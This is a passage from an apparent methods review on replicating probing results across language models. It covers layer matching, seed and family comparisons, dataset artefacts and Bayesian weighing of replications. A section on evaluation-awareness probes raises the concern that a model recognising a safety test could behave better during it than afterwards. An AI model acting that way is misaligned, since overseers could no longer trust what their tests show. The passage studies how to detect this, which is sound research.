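Random guessing would be right about 11 percent of the time for the image networks and 8 percent for the transformers. CKA was clearly the most accurate measure on the image networks, but on the transformers' residual stream, where researchers usually place probes, linear CKA matched the wrong sublayer more than a quarter of the time. CCA did much better there, probably because the tokens far outnumbered the coordinates. Linear CKA is therefore not an obvious default for matching transformer layers.

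One reason may be that neighbouring layers of a residual stream are very similar. Suppose every layer adds an update that is independent of all earlier ones and has the same covariance matrix C. After i layers the activations have covariance iC, and for a later layer j, the covariance between the two layers is also iC. With many inputs, this gives

CKA = ‖iC‖² / (‖iC‖ · ‖jC‖) = i / j

If each layer's update were unrelated to the earlier ones, layers 20 and 21 would still have a CKA of 0.95. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) converts the CKA scores between a model's own layers into an effective number of distinct layers. With unrelated updates, this number is below 2 however deep the model is. For real models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, it ranged from 1.15 to 2.30. When the best-matching layer's CKA is only 0.01 higher than its neighbours', it is safer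 to report a range of layers than a single match.

### Comparing independently trained models

Released models differ in much more than their seed, so there is no known correct matching of their layers to check against. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, looked for diagonal bands in the affinity matrices of 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model, recorded the last token's activation after every layer, and compared layers by mutual 10-nearest neighbours.

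For one text, about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. The neighbours covered unrelated subjects, but many ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. At layer 30 of the Llama model, all ten nearest neighbours were different from those at layer 10, and six of them were also among the text's ten nearest neighbours at layer 40 of the Gemma model.

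All 276 pairs of models had higher average similarity inside the diagonal band than outside it. An ordinary t-test gave p-values no higher than 8 × 10⁻⁷, but it assumes that matrix entries are independent, and neighbouring entries are not. Wolfram and Schein therefore cut each matrix into overlapping blocks of 5 by 5 entries and randomly reassembled them 100,000 times. This preserves the similarity between neighbouring entries but destroys any large-scale pattern. The observed difference was significant for every pair, with p-values no higher than 0.005.

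This is strong evidence that layers correspond in order, but not that they correspond precisely. If the deeper model has n layers and the shallower one has m, the band pairs layer j of the shallower model with layers j to j + n − m of the deeper one. With 42 and 32 layers, each layer of the shallower model is paired with 11 layers of the deeper one. With 80 and 32, it is paired with 49 of 80, so the test can rule out only large mismatches. The 276 pairs are also not independent, because the 24 models include several versions of the same model.

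Wolfram and Schein also found that the most similar layers were always near the same relative depth, though they could still be several layers away from it. In the ice-climbing example, layer 10 is 31 percent of the way through the Llama model, while layer 20 is 48 percent through the Gemma model. The mismatch can be larger between models of very different depths. The first 15 to 20 layers of Llama-3.1-70B correspond almost one-to-one with those of the 32-layer Mistral-7B, while its middle layers match a much smaller number of Mistral layers. Matching layers by relative depth would pair layer 15 of Llama-3.1-70B with layer 6 of Mistral-7B, about nine layers too early.

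Two other studies also support matching layers roughly by relative depth. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) trained linear maps from every layer of one Qwen model to every layer of a deeper one. The errors were smallest between layers at the same relative depth. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) compared Llama 2 chat models of different sizes on programming problems and found the highest CKA scores along the diagonal of the layer-by-layer matrix. Both studies compared models from the same family, where a close match is more likely.

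The choice of inputs can weaken or remove the diagonal. Wolfram and Schein tested three cases that matter for probing:

- **Random strings.** On strings of 100 random characters, early and late layers of different models all resembled one another, mostly because they grouped strings by their last few characters. Middle layers were dissimilar, and there was no diagonal.
- **Instructions.** The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B matched at every depth on web text. On prompts that test instruction-following, their later layers were much less similar.
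- **Translations.** When one model read English book passages and the other read German translations, the diagonal was weak.

A layer match found using web text may not hold for a probe of harmful requests. The choice of similarity measure also matters. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor et al., 2023) compared the last layers of 11 models using four measures that are unaffected by the same transformations. On a commonsense reasoning dataset, the rank correlation between the measures' scores for pairs of models averaged only 0.35.

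### Rules for matching layers

Researchers can use an affinity matrix to choose a layer in several ways, or choose a layer without a matrix. The invented matrix below compares model P, which has three layers, with model Q, which has six.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| P2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| P3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

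Suppose a probe works at P2. The matching rules disagree about where to look in Q.

| Rule | Match for P2 |
|---|---|
| Same relative depth | Q4 |
| Highest score in P2's row | Q2 |
| Highest score in the whole matrix | None, because the rule selects P3 and Q6 |
| Optimal transport with balanced layers | Q2 and Q3 |
| Sequence alignment | Q2 |

One rule is to match layers at the same relative depth. It needs no similarity scores, and researchers can fix it before seeing any results, so they can't choose layers that make the results look better. But it assumes that all models go through the same stages at the same relative pace. Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues tested this assumption on 43 models from ten families in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024). At each layer, they measured how well 12 linguistic features, such as tense, predicted the distances between sentence representations.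 The layer where these features predicted distances best was at a similar relative depth in models of the same family, but at different relative depths in different families. The rule is therefore least reliable for comparisons between families, which provide the strongest evidence of replication.

Architecture can also affect which layers correspond. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) compared a model with a built-in lookup memory to a baseline of the same depth. By CKA, layer 5 of the memory model was most similar to about layer 12 of the baseline, whereas matching by relative depth would have paired it with layer 5. This is probably because the lookup memory reduces the amount of early processing the model needs to do.

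Taking the highest similarity score across all layer pairs can find corresponding layers at different depths, but it also inflates the score, so null calibration has to repeat the search. It can also favour particular depths. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) compared 17 vision models with eight language models, and for 112 of the 136 pairs the highest score fell at a relative depth of 0.9 or more. A researcher with a truth probe from the middle of a network would learn little from the similarity of the last few layers. For a probing claim, it is better to search only the row of the affinity matrix for the probe's layer.

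Even within a row, the position of the highest score can be unstable when neighbouring scores are close. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* reduces this problem by averaging the positions of the five most similar layers, weighted by their scores. The result can be misleading if a layer resembles two distant groups of layers, because the average then falls between them.

**Matching all layers jointly.** Choosing the best match for each layer separately can pair many layers with the same one and leave others unmatched. It can also give different pairs depending on which model comes first. In the example, the best match for Q3 is P3, but the best match for P3 is Q6. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, avoid this by matching all layers at once. For models with L and M layers, they compute the dissimilarity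 Cₗₘ of each pair of layers and find the non-negative weights Pₗₘ that minimise

Σₗₘ PₗₘCₗₘ, where each row of P sums to 1/L and each column to 1/M

These constraints make every layer of a model count equally and can force a poor match. In the invented example, each layer of P must be matched with two layers of Q. P2 is matched with Q2 and Q3, and P3 with Q5 and Q6, so P1 must be matched with Q4 as well as Q1, although its similarity to Q4 is only 0.2. When two models have the same number of layers, the best solution is a one-to-one match. If that match also keeps the layers in order, it can only pair layer 5 with layer 5, so it would miss the shift in the model with a lookup memory.

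Shah and Khosla tested joint and separate matching on six pairs of Llama and Qwen models. They reconstructed each layer of one model from the matched layers of the other and measured the correlation with the real activations. For the Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.558 with joint matching and 0.505 with separate matching, but it was still 0.510 when the joint method's layer matches were randomly shuffled. Across the six pairs, joint matching beat the shuffled version by only 0.009 to 0.048, and the shuffled version beat separate matching in four. Most of joint matching's advantage over separate matching may therefore come from blending several layers rather than finding the right ones.

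The dissimilarities came from matching individual coordinates, which suits residual streams poorly because their coordinates are largely arbitrary. On vision models, allowing rotations raised the reconstruction score substantially, from 0.353 to 0.778 for one pair, and gave a clearer diagonal. Shah and Khosla found that this version required too much compute for language models.

Sequence alignment is another joint method. Jalouzot and colleagues used a version called dynamic time warping to compare how the importance of linguistic features changes through each model's layers. It starts by pairing the two first layers, then moves forward one layer in either model or both at each step until it pairs the two last layers. It chooses the path with the lowest total dissimilarity. In the example, if dissimilarity is 1 minus the score, the best path pairs P1 with Q1, P2 with Q2, and P3 with Q3 to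 Q6. This allows one model to use more layers than the other for the same stage. But the path keeps the layers in order even when the scores are random, so an ordered match is not evidence that the models' layers really correspond in order.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) divides each model at the first layer where a probe for correct answers beats chance, and computes CKA separately before and after that point. This matches models by what a probe can read instead of by layer number. However, the first layer to beat chance depends on the number of test examples, because a larger test can detect a weaker signal. Researchers also can't use a truth probe to align two models and then cite the alignment as evidence that truth appears at the same stage in both.

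Researchers can use all of the source model's layers instead of choosing one. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained a map that reconstructs each layer of a target model from a weighted mixture of all the source model's layers. The weights can change with the input. They tested the map on 42 ordered pairs of seven models, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and compared it with three other rules for combining the source layers. All four versions used the same kind of map between the models' coordinates. The table shows how often the real activation nearest to a reconstructed one is the correct match, which is a standard retrieval score.

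| Rule for combining source layers | Similar sizes | Larger to smaller model | Smaller to larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mixture | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.808 |
| Same relative depth | 0.727 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| Counting back from the last layer | 0.716 | 0.759 | Not applicable |
| Mixture weighted by CKA | 0.544 | 0.634 | 0.567 |

The learned mixture performed best, but on another of the four measures its lead over the best alternative was only 0.005 to 0.014. Its weights roughly followed depth order, with each target layer drawing on a band of neighbouring source layers. Allowing only one source layer lowered every retrieval score. The CKA version did poorly, but it blended all layers, and if their CKA scores are close, such a blend is nearly an even average. Its result therefore doesn't show that choosing the single layer with the highest CKA score is worse than matching by relative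 depth.

Pooling layers makes a replication harder to interpret. Sudakov and colleagues point out that if a network receives all layers as one long list of numbers, the relationship between layers stays hidden in its weights. A probe on pooled layers can show that a property is present somewhere in a model, but not at what stage it appears.

For most probing studies, comparing layers at the same relative depth is a sensible main analysis because researchers can fix the depth in advance. They can then report the probe's score at every layer and use the affinity matrix to check whether a poor result at the chosen layer might be because it doesn't correspond to the layer in the original model.

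### When to choose layers on separate data

Researchers can match layers by relative depth without separate data if they fix the rule before seeing the results. If they search across layers instead, they need separate data to choose one, because the highest of 80 probe scores is partly due to luck. For the city statements, they could choose the layer on part of the training set and use the test set only once.

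Researchers who choose a layer by CKA or another unlabelled comparison should do so with inputs outside the probe's test set. This matters most if they later test whether similarity predicts a probe's success. When researchers transfer a frozen probe to a second model, choosing the layer where the probe is most accurate on labelled examples means using labels to fit the probe to that model, even if its weights never change. A fair comparison would let a newly trained probe use the same labels.

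Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, show that the position of the best layer can differ widely within one model family. They used 504 pairs of sentences containing an ambiguous word, such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". At each layer of nine Pythia models, they tested how well the distance between the word's two activations predicted human ratings of how related the meanings were. The best layer was layer 3 of 6 in the smallest model and layer 24 of 24 in a model with 410 million parameters. The smallest model's best layer explained only 15 percent of the variation in the ratings, compared with 52 percent for the larger model's, so its position may mean little. Rivière and Trott chose each best layer using the same pairs they scored it on, so the reported best scores are probably slightly too high.

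### What it means to be in the middle layers

Studies often report that a property is found "in the middle layers". Trott distinguishes five ways a mechanism in one model can correspond to one in another, and position is only one of them. Trott's examples are about attention heads, but each kind of correspondence has a counterpart for a truth probe.

| Kind of correspondence | What the models share | Counterpart for a truth probe |
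|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job | A new probe succeeds in both models |
| Positional | The same absolute or relative position | The probes succeed at the same layer number or relative depth |
| Developmental | The same timing during training | The probes begin to succeed after a similar amount of training |
| Relational | The same relations to other components | Truth becomes readable after the same earlier steps |
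| Configurational | The same geometric arrangement | Truth has the same direction once the activation spaces are aligned |

Trott considers only functional correspondence strictly necessary for two mechanisms to do the same thing. The other kinds of correspondence add confidence and help describe how the models differ.

Trott's experiment shows that models can correspond in one of these ways without corresponding in the others. Trott examined nine random seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. For every attention head, Trott measured the average share of attention that a token gave to the token just before it. In each model, heads that specialise in the previous token emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95 percent of the variation in the strongest head's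 score. Larger models developed such heads slightly earlier and more strongly.

The heads' positions varied more. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, a difference of one sixth of the network's depth. Across model sizes, there was only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers. If position can vary this much when only the seed changes, a difference of a few layers between a Llama and a Gemma model is weak evidence that they process truth differently.

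There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to probes. Trott measured where heads direct their attention, not how they affect the model's predictions. Each head also belongs to a single layer, but the information it adds to the residual stream can remain readable in many later layers. Moving a head by one layer might therefore shift where a probe starts to succeed without changing the broad shape of the probe's curve.

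A claim about the middle layers should at least state whether it means absolute or relative position. The middle third is roughly layers 10 to 19 in a 28-layer model but layers 27 to 53 in an 80-layer model. A claim about how layers compare with each other may be more likely to hold across models. For example, the truth probe of Poulis and colleagues failed on negated statements in early layers but succeeded from the middle layers on. If a probe on another model also fails on these statements in earlier layers and succeeds in later ones, that part of the result replicates even if the change happens at a different relative depth.

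## Training the same probe afresh in many models

Training a new probe in each model requires no similarity score or map between models, so researchers can repeat the test in dozens of models. If the probes consistently succeed, that is strong evidence that the original result was not an accident of one network, but much weaker evidence that the probes detect the intended property.

### Repeated training runs

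Before comparing models, researchers need to know how much a probe's score varies for reasons unrelated to the model. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) found that changing the random seed used to train a probe could reverse the ranking of two layers. A part-of-speech probe scored 97.48 percent on layer 1 and 97.31 percent on layer 2 with one seed, but 97.38 and 97.48 percent with another. Differences this small mean little unless they hold across several seeds. Voita and Titov proposed a different score, description length, which is the number of bits needed to encode the labels with the probe's help. It is lower when the labels are easier to learn from the activations, and it ranked the layers consistently across five seeds.

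A score can also be stable across seeds without being precise. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports a syntax probe trained three times in each of seven models. Mean accuracy ranged from 0.569 in Gemma-4 E4B Base to 0.986 in Qwen3-14B Instruct. In Llama-3.2-1B Instruct, all three runs gave exactly 0.625. But the accuracy of every run is a multiple of 1/48, so the test set probably has only 48 examples, which would give a score of 0.625 a standard error of about 0.07. Retraining the probe does not reduce this error, because every run uses the same test examples.

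A more demanding check is to retrain the language model itself. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 training runs of Pythia models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The seed determined the initial weights and the order of the training data. At many points during training, the study fitted probes for seven properties, including parts of speech, named entities, sentiment and topic. Probe scores rose from about step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000, with little difference between models of the same size.

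The models' answers were less consistent than the probe scores. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two training runs can therefore produce models that often answer differently, even though probes read the same properties from them about equally well. Each probe used a weighted average of all layers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the properties appeared at the same depth in every run.

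Two of the 50 runs, both at 410 million parameters, had unusual accuracy for their size, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. A researcher who probed only one of those two might have reported a failed replication.

Earlier work on BERT gave more reason for concern. In *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023) used invertible neural networks to map activations between 25 BERT models that differed only in their seed, and found that early layers matched better than late ones. They recommend either probing several seeds or first checking that their representations match. The Pythia results suggest that findings about simple linguistic properties hold across seeds, but nobody has run a comparable public experiment with fifty models of current size.

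### Linguistic properties across model families

The broadest replication is *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), in which Li and Subramani trained probes at every layer of 25 models from about ten families, ranging from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. One set of probes predicted a word's lemma, the dictionary form that "walk" and "walked" share, and another predicted its inflection, such as past tense or plural. The sentences came from annotated collections in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish.

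| Property | Linear probe accuracy in early layers | In late layers | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma | 0.8 to 1.0 | Lower in every model, by varying amounts | Near 0 |
| Inflection | 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 0.6 in most languages |

The shape of the curves replicated better than their height. Lemma accuracy fell from 0.9 to 0.3 in DeBERTa-v3-Large, a relative of BERT, but stayed fairly high in Pythia-6.9B. It fell from 0.95 to 0.25 in Turkish, but only to between 0.6 and 0.8 in Russian. Inflection was also slightly harder to decode in Turkish, with accuracy between 0.85 and 0.92.

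The lemma probes did hardly better than probes trained on a control task. A control task measures what the probe can learn, not how the model stores its knowledge, so Li and Subramani go too far when they conclude from this result that models memorise lexical relationships. A probe that can recognise individual words can learn any label for them, including the lemma. The falling curve probably means that a word's identity is harder to read from later layers. Inflection probes outperformed their controls, but their high accuracy in the first layers suggests that a word's form often reveals its inflection before the model has done much processing.

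A related comparison shows why 25 models provide fewer than 25 separate pieces of evidence. Jalouzot and colleagues profiled linguistic features layer by layer in 43 models, then tested which facts about two models best predicted how similar their profiles were. Release date was the best predictor, followed by model family. Size, depth and the amount of training data mattered less, and architecture type hardly mattered.

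For example, the profile of a middle layer in Pythia-6.9B was close to that of a layer in Mamba-790M, which is much smaller and isn't a transformer, but far from that of a layer in Qwen3-4B, a transformer closer in size. A probe's success in four sizes of Qwen is therefore weaker evidence than its success in one model from each of four families, especially if the families come from different years. Release date is a stand-in for many changes in training and design, so the analysis can't show which of them matters.

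Excluding models can make a family look more uniform than it is. Jalouzot and colleagues left out Pythia-2.8B partly because its profile did not match those of neighbouring Pythia models, and they suspected a corrupted checkpoint. They may be right, but evidence from outside the comparison, such as the loss spikes in the two unusual Pythia runs, is a safer reason to exclude a model.

### Awareness of being tested

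Replication is harder when researchers disagree about what the property is. Evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use, matters because a model that recognises a safety test might behave better during it than afterwards. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes for it in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They tested six probes on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which labels each prompt as evaluation or deployment, and got AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.829. One probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for a count of special characters, but none of these baselines uses the words of the prompt.

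In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure in 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. In each layer they built a mean-shift probe from 203 synthetic prompts and tested it on SAD. They reported that the best probe's score increased with model size as a power law, and proposed using that relationship to forecast the behaviour of larger models.

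*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) then tested the claim with more sizes per family and found no such law. The table gives the best probe's AUROC and relative depth, and the model's accuracy when Manek asked it directly whether each of 400 SAD prompts was a test.

| Model | Best AUROC | Relative depth | Accuracy when asked |
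|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.508 |
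| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 0.515 |

The rank correlation between size and AUROC is −0.09 for the six Qwen models. The Gemma scores fall as size increases, but three scores in random order would do that one time in six. One of the smallest models has the highest score. With 200 prompts in each class, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.7 is about 0.03, so the gap between the 3B and 7B Qwen models is probably real for these prompts, but the gap between the 0.5B and 32B models may not be.

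None of these 11 models was among those used to derive the power law, so Manek's result contradicts the general law more clearly than it does the original measurements. The scoring may also have differed. Chaudhary and colleagues scored each probe by how far its AUROC was from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe that ranked the classes backwards counted as a success. Taking the best layer also favours larger models, which usually have more layers and so more chances of a high score.

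Chaudhary and colleagues also saw this exception in the original study. They excluded Qwen 2.5 from the main analysis because its scores did not increase with size and its best layers were in unusual places. They suspected that Qwen's training data included benchmark questions. Manek tested this for SAD and found no sign of it. Given the first 60 percent of a question, the Qwen models were no better than the others at completing it, and the SAD questions were less predictable than comparable ones for all 11 models. These tests can't rule out broader familiarity with AI evaluations, but they weaken the case for excluding Qwen 2.5.

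The very early peaks in the larger Qwen models point to a problem with the dataset. By Manek's definitions, a relative depth of 0.021 in the 48-layer Qwen model is the input to the first layer, which consists only of token embeddings. The probe's direction there comes from the embeddings of answer tokens such as "A" and "B", before any layer has processed the prompts, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.754. The score must come from differences in vocabulary between the two classes of SAD prompts. Manek tentatively suggests that larger models encode the distinction more abstractly and so make it available sooner, but that can't explain a peak at the embeddings.

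A larger study, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), used the same kind of probe in 35 models and found similar scores. The median relative depth of the best layer was 0.46. The highest AUROC was 0.860, at layer 6 of Llama-3.2-1B. Manek's best result, an AUROC of 0.873, also came from layer 6 of that model. This agreement makes a coding error unlikely, but it doesn't establish what the probes detect, because both studies used SAD.

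Nayan and colleagues also checked whether models with high probe scores were better at recognising tests when asked. Across models, the two correlated at −0.11, and only one of 15 correlations among six measures of evaluation awareness was significant. Even if the probe scores replicate, they may not measure the ability that concerns safety researchers.

### Artefacts that replicate

When every model in a study processes the same dataset, any shortcut in it is available to all of them. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, demonstrated this with probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Evaluation prompts usually look like exam questions and deployment prompts like chat, so a probe can separate them by format alone. Devbunova therefore rewrote real user requests as benchmark questions and added test items that look like conversation. The table shows the share of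 prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Probe's training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test items | User requests | User requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only benchmark questions and user requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe separated the two groups it was trained on almost perfectly, but it had learned to detect their format. Making user requests more formal without changing their structure had almost no effect. The results were similar at every layer reported, so checking more layers would not have exposed the problem. Checking more models probably wouldn't have either, since any competent language model can represent the layout of a multiple-choice question.

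The second probe is better, but it may also rely on a shortcut. Both groups of deployment prompts come from the same collection of user requests, and the test prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts. The probe could have learned to recognise the collection. Testing it on evaluation and deployment prompts from new sources would show whether it had.

Translating a dataset may not remove its artefacts. In the bachelor's thesis *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference*, Ramos Fernandez (2026) probed two models for whether one sentence follows from another. The models were Olmo 3 7B, trained almost entirely on English, and the multilingual Tiny Aya. The probes beat a control task in all four of the dataset's languages, but the share of words that the two sentences have in common depends on the label.

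| Language | Overlap when the second sentence follows | Overlap when the sentences are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| English | 61.0% | 35.7% |
| Spanish | 58.2% | 28.4% |
| Dutch | 53.2% | 28.6% |
| Japanese | 60.5% | 26.5% |

A probe that detects repeated words would have some success in every language and in both models, and it would score higher on the real labels than on a control task with random labels. Word overlap cannot fully explain the results, since in some languages contradictory sentences share as many words as entailing ones, but a convincing replication would use sentence pairs matched for word overlap.

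### How much five successes are worth

Bayes' rule shows how far such results should change a researcher's mind. Suppose a truth probe works in one model, and the possible explanations are that the model represents truth or that the dataset contains an artefact. Each new result multiplies the odds in favour of truth by a likelihood ratio:

P(result | true effect) / P(result | artefact)

Suppose a true effect replicates in a new model with probability 0.9 and an artefact with probability 0.8. Five independent successes multiply the odds of a true effect by (0.9 / 0.8)⁵ = 1.8, which raises its probability from 50 to 64 percent. If the researcher instead runs one control that a true effect would pass with probability 0.9 and an artefact with probability 0.2, passing it multiplies the odds by 4.5 and raises the probability from 50 to 82 percent.

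| Result | Odds of a true effect over an artefact multiply by |
|---|---|
| One success in a new model | 1.125 |
| Five successes | 1.8 |
| One failure in a new model | 0.5 |
| One control passed | 4.5 |
| One control failed | 0.125 |

It would take 13 successes to match the one control. A single failure outweighs five successes, but it can have many causes, which researchers should look into before halving the odds.

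Replication is far more useful for ruling out an accident than for ruling out an artefact. If a true effect would recur in a new model with probability 0.9 and an accident with probability 0.05, each success multiplies the odds of a true effect over an accident by 18, and five successes multiply them by nearly 1.9 million. After two or three successes, the possibility of an accident hardly matters, and further effort should go into ruling out artefacts.

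These numbers are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to the probability that the artefact replicates. If that probability were 0.5 instead of 0.8, five successes would multiply the odds by 19. A text-only baseline helps to estimate it. When word counts alone predict the labels well, nearly every language model will be able to predict them too, so the probability should be close to 1.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the results are independent, which they rarely are. Models learn from overlapping web data, and some descend directly from others. Of the 19 models that Li and Subramani tested on English, six are instruction-tuned versions of another six. If the results of n models all correlate with each other by ρ, their average is only as precise as that of

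n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. With ρ = 0.5, ten models are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of models can be worth more than two. Using 1.8 in place of ten as the number of successes gives a rough factor of 1.24 instead of 3.2.

Controls have the same limitation. A control that misses the artefact in one model will probably miss it in all of them, so passing it in five models does not multiply the odds by 4.5 five times. A different control, for another shortcut, adds more evidence than repeating the same one.

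### Designing a more informative replication

Researchers should still run every control in every model, because a probe can get the same score in two models for different reasons. For the city statements, the controls would include a text-only baseline and negated statements.

New datasets help most when their authors built them independently. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a 2024 post, reports a large test of this kind in one model, Llama-2-13b-chat. Its author trained about 1,500 probes on 18 datasets, using eight methods and ten layers, and tested each on all 18. From the middle layers on, 36 percent of the probes reached more than 80 percent of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the test dataset. The best probe averaged 92.8 percent.

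This measure inflates scores because it doesn't subtract chance. If the best accuracy on a two-way dataset is 60 percent, random guessing reaches 83 percent of that. But the design has the right structure, and researchers could repeat it in other models. In the comments, one of the researchers behind *The Geometry of Truth* reported that truth probes generalised better across datasets in larger LLaMA-2 models.

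Probe results that are stable within one dataset may be less stable on another. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) examined probes for correct answers in 11 models, repeating the analysis with different random splits of the data. The standard deviation of the AUROC was below 0.02 in ten of the models, but it rose to about 0.20 in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B when probes were transferred to a different dataset. Variation that large could turn a success into a failure, so a replication on new data also needs several splits.

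**Untrained networks.** A network with random weights has learned nothing about truth, but its activations still carry information about which words are in the input. If a probe works nearly as well on such a network, the property can be read from the text without training the network. Van der Wal and colleagues made this comparison using models at training step 0. They divided the description length for trained models by that for untrained ones, so a ratio near 1 would mean training had not made the property easier to read. Ratios on syntactic tasks were similar at every model size, while on semantic tasks models above 100 million parameters did better by 5 to 10 percentage points.

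**Choosing models.** Trott compares the problem to sampling in psychology, where a study of one group of people may not apply to others. Models differ in architecture, initial weights and training data, and no one has defined a representative sample of these combinations. Researchers can at least state which population of models they mean to describe. Five models from five developers support a claim about language models in general better than five sizes from one developer. A claim about how a property changes with size requires several sizes in each of several families, and this kind of comparison exposed the weakness of the power law.

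Testing 11 models on 400 prompts gives 4,400 scores, but a standard test that treats them as independent will greatly overstate the evidence, because scores from the same model or family are correlated. One solution is to resample whole families, then models within each family, and recompute the result each time. The procedure should also resample the prompts, using the same selection for every model. With only three families, as in Manek's study, the resulting confidence interval will be crude, and reporting each family's average separately is less misleading than reporting a single p-value.

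### Interpreting a failure

A low score in a second model may mean that the model doesn't represent the property. It may also mean that the model is too weak for the task, the probe is at the wrong layer, or the property is present in a form a linear probe can't read.

| Explanation | What researchers would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Wrong layer | A new probe succeeds at other depths |
| Weaker model | Probes for related, easier properties also do badly, and so does the model when asked |
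| Non-linear encoding | A small neural network succeeds as a probe and passes the same controls |
| Unsuitable training data | A probe trained on examples like those in the test set succeeds |
| Absence | All of these checks fail, on a test set large enough to detect a modest effect |

When a probing result fails to replicate in another model, the choice of layer is the easiest thing to check. In Manek's 3B Qwen model, the best probe was at a relative depth of 0.97. That depth corresponds to layer 62 of 64 in the 32B model, but the best probe there was at layer 2. A researcher who tested only layer 62 could have concluded that the signal was lost when it had only moved to another layer. Training a probe at every layer avoids this mistake, provided that the researcher repeats the whole search with shuffled labels to find out how high the best score would be by chance.

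To test whether the model is too weak, researchers can probe for something easier in the same sentences. Inflection is a good choice, since probes for it succeeded in every model that Li and Subramani tested. If the inflection probe also fails, something is probably wrong with the activations or the code. If it succeeds but probes for slightly harder properties fail, the model may lack the ability. Jalouzot and colleagues excluded three small Pythia models for this reason, after finding that none of the linguistic features they studied predicted the models' activations well.

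Prompting the model directly is a useful check on a probe that fails. If the model answers correctly, the information must be somewhere in the network, and the probe is probably at fault. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the network may still contain the information. Olmo did very badly on the Japanese inference task when Ramos Fernandez prompted it, yet probes recovered the labels from its middle and later layers. Manek's 1B Llama model had the best probe score but near-chance accuracy when prompted, even though Manek counted only the 60 percent of its answers in a usable format.

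A non-linear probe can find information that a linear one misses, but it can also memorise more, so it needs its own controls. The comparison also depends on the non-linear probe's design. For inflection, Li and Subramani found that a small neural network did no better than a linear probe, which suggests that the linear probe missed little. For lemmas, they report that the network was more accurate on the English models, but it trailed the linear probe by 0.2 to 0.5 in a comparison across languages. The network had only 64 hidden units for thousands of lemmas, so it may have been too narrow. Their conclusion that later layers encode lemmas non-linearly therefore needs testing with larger networks.

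Poor training data can also make a representation seem absent. Manek's probe for Gemma-2-9B, trained on the 203 synthetic prompts, had an AUROC of 0.660 on SAD. Nayan and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe on SAD itself. It scored at least 0.98 on rewritten versions of prompts it had not seen, even where rewriting reduced Gemma-2-9B's own accuracy from 0.575 to 0.338. The activations evidently contained much more information about the labels than Manek's probe had detected. Nayan and colleagues take this as evidence that the model really represents the evaluation context. But rewriting a prompt usually preserves its topic, so the probe may have learned which topics are typical of each class.

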